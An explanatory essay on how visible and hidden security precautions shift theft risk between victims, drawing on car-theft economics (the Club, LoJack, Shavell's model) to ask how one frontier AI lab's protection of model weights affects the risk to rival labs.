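# Visible and hidden security measures at AI labs, and their effects on other labs

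## Why one lab's security matters to other labs

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Like a household or a shop, a lab takes precautions against theft. A precaution is anything a possible victim does or buys to prevent theft or reduce the loss from it, and it can change the risk to people who had no say in it. For example, a burglar who notices an alarm on one house may try the house next door. But if he hears that many houses in town have silent alarms, and doesn't know which, he may stop burgling there.

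Hackers who want a powerful model and think one lab is too hard to break into may attack a competitor instead, or they may conclude that no lab is worth attacking. Their choice depends largely on what they know about each lab's defences, which labs can partly control.

### What a thief gets from model weights

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. The essay *Situational Awareness* describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". A leading model's file takes up terabytes, but a thief can still copy it, and anyone with the copy can run the model.

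*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because producing them takes everything that is expensive about building a model: data, research and computing power. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, a model of the same generation. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time.

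Weights are also easier to guard than most of what a lab knows. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that research know-how is held in code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. Weights are a single digital object, so a lab can limit the number of copies, and most of its staff can work without reading the whole file.

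Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* describes several motives for stealing a model's weights. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief could train those refusals away and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. A thief might also sell the weights to a government, perhaps for $100 million or more, or release them to everyone on principle. Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research, because a country that is behind could use it to catch up. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that, for testing and research, labs keep internal versions of their models without the usual safeguards, so a thief who stole one would have less work to do before misusing it.

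Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money from a stolen model. A thief who sold access to it would have to compete with the original lab, which has more hardware and lower costs. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones, and this lowers the price of a stolen copy. These doubts apply more to criminals than to states, which don't need to make a profit. States are interested, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes labs recruiting former intelligence staff to deal with foreign spies.

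### Which thieves would settle for another lab's model

One lab's defences can push a thief towards another lab only if the other lab's model would also serve the thief's purpose. Several labs have models good enough to help write malicious software, so a thief who wants that help would sensibly target whichever model is easiest to steal. A government that wants a particular unreleased model because it accelerates research has fewer labs to target, and may have only one.

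Attackers must also have limited resources, or they would not need to choose between labs. The most capable states are short of teams. RAND describes their most ambitious operations as rare and costly, with staff who tailor the work to a single organisation. These states may also be short of "zero-days", software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. A zero-day can be used in many break-ins, but each use risks exposing it. Banerjee suggests that a successful theft might lead labs to tighten their security so much that the attacker gets only one chance, though he would not be surprised if there were many.

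However, RAND also notes that a state that has already built its hacking tools needs few additional resources to use them again. Such a state might attack every lab, in which case one lab's strong security would do little to divert it to others.

The best recent evidence on how foreign rivals treat American labs concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, without access to the weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) reports that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, trying to get the best capabilities of each. This is evidence against assuming that American models are interchangeable to a foreign buyer or spy. It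 is weaker evidence about weight theft, because targeting another lab would require another break-in, not just more subscriptions.

The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes the Chinese theft of plans for a fighter jet whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and the attackers broke into some of the less secure ones, then used that access to get into others. The case shows that attackers look for less secure firms, at least when several firms hold parts of what they want, and that they can use a weak firm to get into a strong one. Rival labs do not build one product together, but they may depend on the same suppliers, and RAND lists suppliers among the routes to a lab's weights.

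### The steering-wheel lock and the hidden tracker

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on someone other than the party whose choice caused it. Their standard example for theft compares two car security devices.

The Club is a metal bar that locks the steering wheel. Anyone who looks through the window can see it, so it is a visible precaution, one that an attacker can detect before choosing a target. LoJack is a small radio transmitter. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) explains that the installer puts it in one of many possible places in the car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow the signal with specially equipped cars and helicopters. No sticker marks the car, so LoJack is a hidden precaution, one that an attacker cannot tie to a particular target before attacking. Thieves may still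 know that such trackers exist and may estimate what share of cars carry one. The share of targets that attackers think carry a hidden precaution is called its believed prevalence.

A thief who sees a Club locked to a steering wheel can move on to the next car. This is diversion, the shift of attacks from a protected target to another, and it is a negative externality for the next car's owner. The economist Barry Nalebuff thinks this is all the Club does: "It just shifts it to the next person" (quoted at second hand by the security writer Schneier in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures*). LoJack, a hidden tracker, gives a thief no reason to prefer one car to another, but it can make car theft less rewarding overall. If the total number of attacks falls as a result, that is deterrence, and it also benefits people who never bought a tracker. Ayres and Levitt (1998) drew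 this contrast in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* and then measured the externality for LoJack.

Precautions hurt the neighbours when they give a thief information that helps him sort the easy targets from the hard ones, so the pattern of visible precautions hurting neighbours and hidden ones helping them has exceptions. Landsburg (1997), in *Property Is Theft*, gives the example of a householder whose video cameras cover the street in front of two houses. A burglar can see the cameras, and the neighbour still gains. Landsburg also allows that if enough drivers bought alarms and Clubs, car theft might stop paying and some thieves would quit.

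Owners and the public can want different things from security. Schneier observes that an alarm that sends the burglar next door satisfies the homeowner but does nothing for the local police. Conversely, few people want a silent alarm that leaves the burglar in the house until the police arrive, even if a town full of silent alarms would have less burglary. Landsburg concludes that buyers left to themselves will choose too many Clubs, which are visible steering-wheel locks, and too few hidden trackers.

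A tracker can help a car's owner because the police may recover the car from the thief. This is an example of loss reduction, a decrease in what an attacker gets once an attack on a protected target has begun. A copied file can't be recovered the way a car can, so a lab that wants to reduce the loss has to catch the intruder before the copy is complete or make the copy less useful.

### RAND's five security levels

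People mostly compare AI labs' defences using a scale from RAND's 2024 report, which grades a lab by the strongest class of attacker it can probably withstand. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make only a moderate effort or have no particular target. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 should stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in 2026.

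The leading labs are probably around SL3, the middle security level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already put frontier labs in general at roughly SL3. By these accounts, a criminal gang would struggle to break into either company, but a determined intelligence service would not. The episode also shows that a lab does not fully control what outsiders hear about its security level.

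### What a lab reveals, and what it builds

"Being open about security" can mean disclosing at least three things. A lab can reveal that it uses a kind of defence, such as decoys, which are fake files, accounts or systems placed so that any use of them exposes an intruder. It can reveal where a defence is, such as which of its servers holds the decoys. Or it can reveal how strong its overall security is, for instance by announcing that it meets SL3.

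The LoJack scheme depended on thieves knowing that the trackers existed but not which cars had them. An attacker may want to know which lab uses a defence and also which machines inside the lab to avoid. Announcing a security level does not reveal which machines are defended, but it does give some indication of which kinds of defence the lab has, because RAND's lists of measures are public and decoys (which RAND calls honeypots) appear at SL3. The announcement is also a claim about the weakest route into the lab, since in RAND's view heavy spending on defence against one kind of attack does not make up for weak defence against another.

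RAND's researchers accept that labs cannot responsibly share some information about their security, and one of the measures at SL4 is to treat the details of the weight security system as sensitive. They also want governments to be able to judge whether a lab's measures provide real protection. Publishing a lab's overall security level while withholding the details seems a natural compromise, but it may not be good for other labs, because attackers could use the published levels to compare them.

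A lab can harden itself, making it more difficult to rob, without telling anyone, or publicise security it doesn't have. Landsburg mentions a cheap piece of foam rubber that looks like a Club from a distance. It sends thieves to the next car as long as they think it is real, but it stops nobody who tries the door. He also describes choosing an Acura over a Toyota because Acura fitted a security system to every car, so professional thieves knew his blinking light was real. The LoJack tracker is hardening that nobody can see on the car. In the economist Gonzalez Navarro's work on LoJack, the benefit to other owners depends crucially on what thieves know about which cars have it.

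Strengthening security and publicising it can affect rival labs differently. If a lab strengthens its security quietly, attackers choose their targets as before, but more of them fail at that lab. Some will be caught or run out of resources, and others will move on to a competitor. If the lab publicises its security level, attackers can take it into account before committing any resources.

Publicising a lab's security level can raise, lower or leave unchanged the risk to its rivals, compared with keeping the same defences secret. The risk rises if the announcement leads an attacker to target a rival instead of the announcing lab. It falls if attackers infer that the whole industry has become harder to steal from, or if a capable state learns that the announcing lab is within its reach and attacks it instead of a rival. The risk stays the same if attackers already knew the security level,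 don't believe the announcement, or were going to attack every lab anyway.

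## How a precaution changes the risk to its owner and to others

Whether one person's precautions help or harm other people depends on how thieves respond to them. *Private security and the public safety* (Clotfelter, 1978), an early treatment of the problem, discusses how a single potential victim's reasons to guard against crime can differ from those of potential victims as a group. According to *Alarming Behavior*, Collett-Schmitt's dissertation on burglar alarms, Clotfelter argues that a criminal's gain probably does not make up for the victim's loss, so a household that diverts a crime to someone else imposes a real cost on them. He concludes that too many households buy security because they ignore that cost.

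Clotfelter also found that people at higher risk of crime were more likely to take almost every precaution studied, according to Zimmerman (2010) in *Deterrence from self-protection measures in the ‘market model’ of crime*. This makes field data hard to interpret, because security can be most common where crime is worst even if it works.

In Clotfelter's analysis, precautions change the chance of a theft but not how much the thief takes, and he gives no explicit account of how thieves behave. The economist Steven Shavell added such an account and let precautions affect the amount taken. Both additions matter for comparing hidden and visible precautions.

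### Shavell's thieves and households

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, imagines many identical households, many identical thieves and no police. Everyone is risk-neutral, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 matters to them as much as a certain loss of $100.

Each household spends x dollars on precautions and has a probability p of a break-in. A thief who gets in takes s(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar spent reduces the loss by less than the one before. The household wants to minimize p·s(x) + x, its average loss to thieves plus its spending on precautions.

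Each thief decides how much effort to put into stealing. One unit of effort gets him into one house, where he takes s(x), and each further unit is more of a burden than the last. He keeps stealing until the burden of the next break-in would equal what he would take. If every household protects itself better, he takes less from each one, so he breaks into fewer houses.

The chance p that any one household suffers a break-in is the thieves' total effort divided by the number of households. Deterrence enters the model through p, which depends on how well protected households are in general. A single household among thousands has almost no influence on the thieves' total effort, so it takes that total as given when it decides what to buy.

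### What one household gains

Shavell's example of a hidden precaution is a safe. A thief can't tell whether a house has one until he is inside, so buying a safe does not change the chance that he breaks in. The household's only benefit is loss reduction, and it keeps spending until

−p s′(x) = 1.

Here s′(x) is the change in the thief's haul when the household spends one more dollar. It is negative, so the minus sign turns it into a saving. The left side is the average saving from one more dollar of precautions, and the right side is the dollar itself. Suppose the chance of a break-in is 10% and another dollar spent on the safe would reduce the haul by $10. The average saving is then $1, so the household has no reason to spend more.

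Iron bars on the windows are visible, so they also affect which house the thief picks. Shavell writes p₁ for the change in a household's own chance of a break-in when it alone spends more and the others spend what they did before. The household now spends until

−p₁ s(x) − p s′(x) = 1.

Diversion, the new first term, is the drop in the household's own risk multiplied by what a thief would have taken. If a thief would have taken $1,000 and one more dollar spent on bars lowers the household's risk by 0.05 percentage points, diversion is worth 50 cents. The buyer of a safe stops when the next dollar spent would return only $1. At that point, the buyer of bars still gets $1.50 for the next dollar and keeps spending. People therefore spend less on precautions that thieves cannot see, which is Shavell's first proposition.

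The extra 50 cents comes at other households' expense, and it does not last. Because the households are identical, they all end up buying the same bars, and then none of them diverts thieves to another. Each household was right to expect that bars would send thieves next door, given what its neighbours had at the time, but the neighbours reasoned the same way.

How far this race goes depends on how accurately thieves can judge each house's protection. Shavell assumes that they make some errors and choose the house that looks easiest. If they made no errors, a household could escape theft by spending slightly more than everyone else, and the others would have the same reason to outspend it. Spending could settle only at a level so high that nobody steals. Even that might not be stable, because a household might prefer to take no precautions rather than pay so much.

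Later models also find such races. In *Private Security* (Hui-Wen and Png, 1994), when one potential victim adds visible security, the others spend more as well. In *Crime, wealth, and protection* (Decreuse, Mongrain and van Ypersele), criminals choose how much effort to put into comparing houses. They compare more carefully in rich neighbourhoods, so owners there have more reason to outdo each other's security, and can spend so much that criminals prefer poorer neighbourhoods. The number of criminals in this model is fixed, so the spending moves crime around without reducing it.

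### What victims would choose together

Shavell then asks what households would spend if they could decide jointly, as the members of a condominium association might. They would take into account that when everyone's protection improves, thieves put in less effort. Together they would spend until

−p′(x) s(x) − p s′(x) = 1.

p′(x) is the change in each household's risk when every household spends one more dollar. Multiplying it by the haul gives the value of deterrence. The diversion term disappears because households that all buy the same bars cannot divert thieves to one another.

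A household deciding alone how much to spend on a hidden precaution, such as a safe, counts only the reduction in its own losses. Households deciding together would also count deterrence, so each spends less alone than the group would choose. If an extra dollar from every household would lower everyone's risk by 0.02 percentage points, deterrence is worth 20 cents to each of them. A household acting alone stops when the next dollar saves it $1.00, because it can't get those 20 cents by buying a better safe on its own. If every household spent that next dollar, each would save $1.20.

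People may buy too many or too few visible precautions. A household acting alone considers the value of diverting thieves to other houses, whereas the group considers the value of deterring theft altogether. If diversion is worth more, people buy too many visible precautions, and if deterrence is worth more, they buy too few. Shavell gives the example of a householder who thinks that bars will almost certainly send a thief elsewhere, when bars on every house would only halve the amount of theft. That householder has too strong a reason to buy bars. But when thieves are very bad at judging how well a house is protected, visible precautions divert almost none of them. These precautions then work much like hidden ones, and people buy too few of them.

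Hotte and van Ypersele (2008), in *Individual protection against property crime*, go further and find that visible protection always has a negative externality, and that hidden protection deters crime generally. In their analysis, a household's visible protection reduces the effort criminals put into robbing it but leaves the payoff from each unit of that effort unchanged, as one would expect if criminals move between houses until effort pays equally well at all of them.

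The same reasoning helps to explain their surprising result that a victim with visible protection is worse off when crime in general pays less. If other houses become less rewarding, a thief who can compare them will accept a house he would previously have passed over. So a lower overall return to crime, which Shavell counts as a benefit to everyone, does not protect the neighbours of a house with new bars. When protection is hidden, a lower overall return makes victims safer.

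The word "always" applies to precautions that protect only their owner, unlike Landsburg's cameras, which also cover the house next door. Zimmerman reports two more arguments, from Benson and Mast, that visible security can reduce crime overall. Guards that shops hire to stop shoplifters may also protect passers-by from robbery. And if visible security became common, easy targets would take longer to find, which is a reason to think some thieves would quit, as Landsburg suggests.

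### Two houses and one thief

The effect of a precaution depends heavily on what the thief knows. Suppose two houses each contain a prize worth 100 to both the thief and its owner. The thief has time for one attempt, which succeeds half the time and involves effort and risk equivalent to a loss of 40. On average he gains 50 − 40 = 10, so he picks a house at random and makes the attempt. Each prize has a 25% chance of being stolen, for a total risk of 50%.

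Now one owner installs a device that cuts the thief's chance of success at that house to 20%. He would lose 20 on average from an attempt there.

| What the owners do and what the thief knows | What the thief does | Risk to the first house | Risk to the second house | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither house has the device | Picks at random | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| The first house has it, visibly | Attacks the second | 0% | 50% | 50% |
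| The first house has it, hidden; he knows that one of the two has it | Attacks neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The first house has it, hidden; he has no idea | Picks at random | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Both houses have it, visibly | Attacks neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the device is visible, the thief attacks the other house, whose risk doubles, and the total risk does not change. If it is hidden but he knows that one of the houses has it, his chance of success at a house picked at random is the average of 20% and 50%, or 35%. He would lose 5 on average by attacking, so he attacks neither house and both owners are safe. If he has never heard of the device, he attacks as before, and the total risk falls only because he may pick the house that has it.

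The hidden device deters the burglar only if he believes that a randomly chosen house has more than a one-in-three chance of being protected, because only then is his average gain negative. With two houses and at most one device, he must be more than two-thirds sure that somebody bought it, so a rumour he only half believes would not stop him.

The example also reproduces Shavell's results about spending. A visible device reduces its first buyer's expected loss by 25, because that owner's risk falls from 25% to zero. A hidden device that the thief has not heard of reduces the buyer's expected loss by only 15. If either device costs 20, an owner who ignores any effect on the thief's beliefs will buy the visible one but not the hidden one. Yet a single hidden device that the thief knows about would reduce the two owners' combined expected loss by 50.

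If visible devices cost 30, they can leave both owners worse off. Neither owner would buy first, since the benefit is only 25. But once one has bought, the other faces an expected loss of 50 and will buy too. Each has then spent 30 to avoid an original expected loss of 25, and neither can safely give up the device while the other keeps it.

Installing one visible device does not reduce the total amount of theft, but installing two stops it. Collett-Schmitt reports a similar all-or-nothing result from de Meza and Gould, who concluded that it is efficient for either every household or no household to have a burglar alarm. Their conclusion depends on assuming that the expected loss from burglary rises with the number of households that install alarms.

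### How well the model fits AI labs

In Shavell's model, households are so numerous that none of them can affect thieves' overall effort. There are only a few frontier labs, so one lab's security can noticeably change both how rewarding it is to attack the industry and the risk to each rival. Suppose an attacker is choosing one of five equally protected labs. If one lab visibly hardens and the attacker turns to the other four, each of those faces a quarter more risk than before. In a city of thousands of houses, the added risk to each neighbour would be too small to notice.

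Each lab also has more reason to care about deterrence because there are few labs. Suppose there are five labs with the same odds, costs and prize as the two houses, and an attacker who knows how many labs have a hidden defence but not which ones. If one lab has a hidden defence, he still attacks, because his average chance of success is 44% and he expects to gain 4. If a second lab adds one, his chance drops to 38% and he expects to lose 2, so he gives up.

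The second lab has then removed its own expected loss of 10. It would have saved only 6 if the attacker had not known about its defence. But the five labs together have saved 44, so most of the benefit still goes to others, and each lab may prefer to wait for another to act. Having few labs therefore reduces the shortfall in hidden protection but does not remove it. A few labs should also find it easier to reach a joint decision than thousands of households would.

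These calculations assume an attacker for whom theft is barely worthwhile. If the prize in the two-house example were worth 1,000 to the thief and everything else stayed the same, he would attack even if both houses were visibly hardened, because he would still gain 160 on average. In Hui-Wen and Png's model too, extra security is more likely to divert criminals instead of deterring them when the property is more valuable or other victims are easier to find. Against a thief who values a model's weights very highly, a hidden defence helps mainly by making his attempts fail. In the example, it would still cut the total risk from 50% to 35%, while a visible device at one house would leave it at 50%.

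#### What attackers know about hidden defences

Shavell assumes that thieves know how well protected houses generally are, even though they can't see inside a particular one. He justifies this by saying that they learn it from long experience. Burglars break into many houses and would notice if safes became common. Attackers have had little such experience with the weights of leading models, since RAND counted only one or two leaks. Spies can learn about a lab's defences from failed attempts, recruits and stolen documents, but each attacker may learn something different, and it may be that none has an accurate picture of the industry's defences.

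Attackers' mistaken beliefs can make hidden defences more or less effective. The criminologists Clarke and Weisburd describe crime prevention measures that also reduced crimes they did not target, which they attribute partly to offenders' uncertainty about how much the risk had increased. In the two-house example, a thief who believes that both houses have hidden devices leaves both alone, even if neither does. But an attacker who has never heard of a lab's hidden defence will not be deterred by it, however good it is. Deterrence therefore depends more on how many labs attackers believe are protected than on how many actually are. The actual number matters more for how often attacks succeed.

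A lab that wants to divert attackers to other targets may prefer to reveal its defences. Shavell notes that owners have a reason to reveal a hidden precaution, for example with a decal on a car window, even when revealing it does not benefit society.

#### Whether the theft itself counts as a loss

Shavell's measure of what is good for society is the hardest part of his model to apply to labs. He adds up what households spend on precautions and what thieves spend in effort, and he leaves out the value of the stolen goods, because theft only moves them from one person to another. By this measure, the best level of precautions is the one at which

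−p′(x) s(x) = 1.

A precaution against theft benefits society only through deterrence, because thieves who give up stealing stop wasting effort. Shavell gives the example of a precaution that makes a $1,000 theft 10% less likely, which is worth $100 to the victims. It is also worth $100 to society, because a thief keeps stealing until the effort of one more theft is worth about as much as the goods, so preventing that last theft saves about $1,000 of effort. Reducing the loss from a theft has no such benefit, since a safe that keeps half the jewels from a burglar only changes who ends up with them.

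Victims acting together would spend more on precautions than is good for society, because they value reducing their losses, which society does not. Victims acting alone might spend too much or too little, whether their precautions are hidden or visible.

Mikos (2006), in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, calls it controversial to count a criminal's gain as part of social welfare. Shavell himself points out that stolen goods may get damaged or go to people who value them less than their owners did. He adds that anyone who counts stolen property as a social loss and ignores the thieves' effort should instead compare precautions with the level victims would choose jointly.

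For model weights, even the level of security that labs would choose together is too low. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the lab loses only business and reputation. People later harmed by someone using the stolen model may lose much more, and they have no part in the lab's decision. RAND cites both national security and intellectual property as reasons to protect these models.

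Suppose each theft costs the lab 100 and everyone else 900. Preventing it is then worth ten times as much to society as to the lab. Labs that agreed on a common level of security but counted only their own losses would spend too little, whereas in Shavell's result victims acting together spend too much. Loss reduction also becomes a benefit to society, because nobody can misuse the model if the lab catches an intruder before the copy is complete.

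In Shavell's model, households are identical, so diverting a theft from one to another does not reduce the total harm. Mikos objects that real victims differ in how much a crime hurts them, and that those who would suffer most tend to buy the most protection. When their precautions divert a thief to someone who will suffer less, the total harm falls even though the number of crimes does not. A visible defence at the lab with the most dangerous model might also reduce the total harm, if it diverted attackers to a lab whose model could do less damage.

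Mikos's argument is weaker for AI labs, for two reasons. First, it relies on criminals often gaining nothing extra from robbing the victims who would suffer most, just as a thief gains nothing from a stolen ring's sentimental value. But the abilities that make a model dangerous can also make it more attractive to steal, so an attacker may not accept a weaker one. Second, a lab chooses its security according to its own likely losses. A lab with a dangerous model but little revenue to protect might buy less security than a richer competitor with a safer model. The competitor's visible defences would then divert attackers to the more dangerous model.

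## What the LoJack study found about hidden protection

Shavell's model predicts that people will buy too little hidden protection, but it doesn't quantify how much their neighbours lose as a result. Ian Ayres, a law professor, and Steven Levitt, an economist, estimated that loss from the spread of LoJack, the hidden car tracker, through American cities. Their paper, *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, was the first thorough attempt to measure how much one person's hidden protection benefits others.

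### What LoJack did for its buyer

Police recovered about 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. NBER puts the average loss from a theft at $1,000 for a car with the tracker and $4,000 for a car without it. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) gives the price of LoJack as $695, which the owner paid once, at the dealership. It also cites a slightly smaller gap in recovery rates, 90% compared with 63%.

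These benefits all reduce the owner's loss from theft. Buying LoJack should not change a car's own chance of being stolen, so Ayres and Levitt could treat any fall in a city's car thefts as an externality. With a visible device such as the Club, they would have had to separate the protection it gave its owner from the thefts it diverted to other cars.

### Comparing cities with and without LoJack

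Police need special equipment to follow the signal, so the company had to win the cooperation of local forces and entered one market at a time. It started in Massachusetts in 1986, expanded to South Florida in 1988 and three more markets in 1990, and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. The tracker spread slowly because dealers installed it in new cars. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides about the study, puts coverage at 2% of all cars five years after the company entered an area.

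The study covers 57 cities with more than 250,000 people, from 1981 to 1994. LoJack arrived in different cities in different years, so Ayres and Levitt could compare the change in theft in a city that had just got it with the change over the same years in cities that had not. A national recession would affect all the cities at about the same time, so it would be hard to mistake for an effect of LoJack. They also collected data on each city's economy, police and age structure, all of which can affect crime.

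However, the company did not choose its markets at random. According to the slides, the LoJack cities averaged 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 people, compared with 12 across all the cities, and had nearly twice the average population. A before-and-after comparison would be misleading if the company entered cities when theft was unusually high and would have fallen anyway, though a consistently high theft rate would matter little. Police forces that agreed to work with LoJack may also have been getting tougher on car thieves in other ways. Staggered entry solves neither problem, because both could occur in each city LoJack entered.

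Ayres and Levitt found no appreciable change in crimes other than car theft. If car theft had fallen because a city's economy or policing had improved in general, burglary and robbery should probably have fallen too, so this is some evidence that LoJack caused the drop. It also suggests that car thieves did not switch to other crimes. The drop could still have had a cause that affected only car theft, such as a new police squad for stolen vehicles.

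### How much theft fell

Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three trackers installed in central cities prevented one car theft a year, NBER reports. Theft also fell in the rest of the state, though by less, which is evidence that thieves did not simply move to the suburbs. Some may have moved to cities without LoJack, which would have raised theft in the cities used for comparison and made the estimate too high.

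Popular accounts often report a larger effect. The newspaper column that Schneier quotes credits LoJack with cutting car theft in Boston by 50%. Boston's theft rate did fall by half after LoJack arrived, while the rate fell by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. But these declines also include the effects of everything else that happened in those cities.

By a rough calculation, preventing one theft for every three trackers would produce a fall close to the one in Los Angeles but far smaller than the one in Boston. The average LoJack city had 1.4 million people and about 25,000 car thefts a year. If it had one car for every two people, 2% coverage would mean 14,000 trackers. They would prevent about 4,700 thefts a year, or just under a fifth of the total. Boston had had LoJack the longest and may have had more trackers, but it would have needed coverage of about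 5% to halve its thefts at this rate.

The rate also could not have lasted if LoJack had become common, because on the same assumptions, 11% coverage would have eliminated every car theft in the city. The benefit of each extra tracker must shrink well before that point. Ayres and Levitt described their estimate of the benefit as historical.

### Who got the benefit, and the case for a subsidy

If a theft costs $4,000 and each tracker prevents a third of a theft, each tracker is worth about $1,333 a year to other people. This fits the figure of over $1,300 that Cook and MacDonald take from the study. The buyer gains much less. With 18 thefts per 1,000 people and one car for every two people, a car has a 3.6% chance of being stolen each year. LoJack saves its owner $3,000 if the car is stolen, or $108 a year on average.

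The buyer's share in this example is 7 or 8% of the total benefit. Ayres and Levitt put it at less than 10%. They also estimated that an additional tracker in a high-crime area had brought society benefits worth as much as 15 times its cost. An uninsured owner in such an area could still gain from buying LoJack, but if the owner is insured, most of the saving goes to the insurance company.

In *Lojack as a collective good*, Henry Farrell (2004) describes turning down LoJack at a car dealership and then realising that a self-interested buyer would do the same, partly because any trackers in his neighbours' cars already protect his own for free. One reader replied that he had bought LoJack for purely selfish reasons, because it took 15% off his comprehensive insurance and would get his car back quickly if it were stolen.

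Insurance discounts could pay LoJack buyers for the benefit they give others, but Ayres and Levitt found that existing discounts were far too small. Cook and MacDonald explain why competition does not raise them. An insurer that persuades a customer to install LoJack gains only in proportion to its market share, because most of the thefts prevented are of cars that other companies insure. An insurer with a tenth of the market would get about $133 of the $1,333.

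Governments can require larger discounts. When Cook and MacDonald wrote, only nine states made insurers give discounts for anti-theft devices. Massachusetts required the largest, at least 25% off for a car with both an anti-theft device and a recovery system. The study's figures would justify much larger discounts. With a benefit of $1,333 a year, a subsidy covering the whole $695 price would pay for itself in about six months, though this would not hold once LoJack was common. The column that Schneier quotes also proposes taxing the visible alternative, with towns charging households perhaps $2,000 a year for an audible burglar alarm and nothing for a silent one.

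### How 2% of cars could be enough

In the example of two houses and one thief, the thief gave up only if he thought that more than a third of houses had the hidden device. A tracker in just one car out of 50 could still affect a whole city's thieves, partly because professional thieves steal many cars and partly because a tracked car can do them far more harm than a failed burglary.

The slides give the example of a "chop shop", a business that takes stolen cars apart to sell the pieces. Suppose it handles 50 cars a year and 3% of cars have LoJack. The chance that all 50 are untracked is 0.97 to the 50th power, or 22%, so the shop has a 78% chance of receiving at least one tracked car in a year. The calculation assumes that the cars arrive independently and that nobody can spot the tracker.

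| Cars handled in a year | Chance of at least one tracked car at 2% coverage | Chance at 3% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 78% |
| 100 | 87% | 95% |

A busy chop shop can't ignore these odds the way a teenager who takes one car for a joyride can, because one tracked car leads the police to the building, where they may find the remains of many others. NBER reports that LoJack had led to the break-up of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone, and that the arrest rate for stolen cars with LoJack was three times the rate for those without.

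The penalty has to be large because the trackers are rare. Let g be what a thief clears on an ordinary car, after allowing for his effort and the usual risks, and let L be what a tracked car costs him. If a share q of cars have trackers, stealing stops being worthwhile when

qL > (1 − q)g.

At 2% coverage, L must be more than 49 times g, and at 3% more than 32 times. A prison sentence could easily be that large a loss, particularly for a thief who makes little on each car. In the two-house example, the thief lost only twice as much from an attempt on the protected house as he gained on average from an unprotected one, so he would be deterred only if he expected protection at more than one house in three.

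Arrests can also reduce theft without deterring anyone, because a thief in prison can't steal cars. At a theft rate of 3.6%, 28 trackers lead to about one theft of a tracked car each year. Ayres and Levitt estimate that those 28 trackers also prevent about nine thefts. If only one in ten thefts of tracked cars led to the arrest of someone who would otherwise have stolen another 100 cars that year, arrests alone would prevent ten thefts for each tracked car stolen. Cook and MacDonald favour a similar explanation, that LoJack helps the police catch very active thieves and chop-shop owners they would not otherwise have caught.

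A city's theft figures can't show how much of the fall came from fear and how much from arrests. A randomised trial in Arizona, described in City Journal, suggests that extra arrests don't always reduce theft. Number-plate readers mounted on patrol cars led to more recoveries and arrests but no decline in car theft. The extra arrests may have been too few, or of thieves who stole too little, to make a difference. Whether fear or arrests reduced theft matters for other hidden defences, because one that only makes attempts fail does not take attackers out of action as an arrest does.

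### Other explanations for the fall

Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of the American data, so the main challenges to the estimate are indirect. The most serious concerns electronic engine immobilisers, which prevent a car from starting without the right key. Graham Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, argues that immobilisers caused the entire 80% fall in the US vehicle theft rate between 1990 and 2020.

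General Motors began fitting immobilisers to its most frequently stolen models in 1986, the year LoJack started in Massachusetts. Farrell compared these models with similar ones that did not get them. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, the average annual theft rate of new cars fell by 78% for the models that got immobilisers and by only 4% for the others. This is strong evidence that immobilisers worked, and the period covers most of the years in the LoJack study.

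But manufacturers sold cars with immobilisers nationwide, including in cities without LoJack, so immobilisers could explain Ayres and Levitt's result only if they reduced theft more in the LoJack cities. That is possible, because those cities had more theft to begin with and may have had more of the models that General Motors protected. However, the national theft rate did not peak until 1991, so immobilisers had not yet reduced theft overall when LoJack entered its first five markets.

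LoJack may well have greatly reduced car theft in a dozen markets while immobilisers caused most of the national decline. Cook and MacDonald judged in 2011 that the evidence was much stronger for LoJack than for better locks, but Farrell's comparison has since closed much of that gap.

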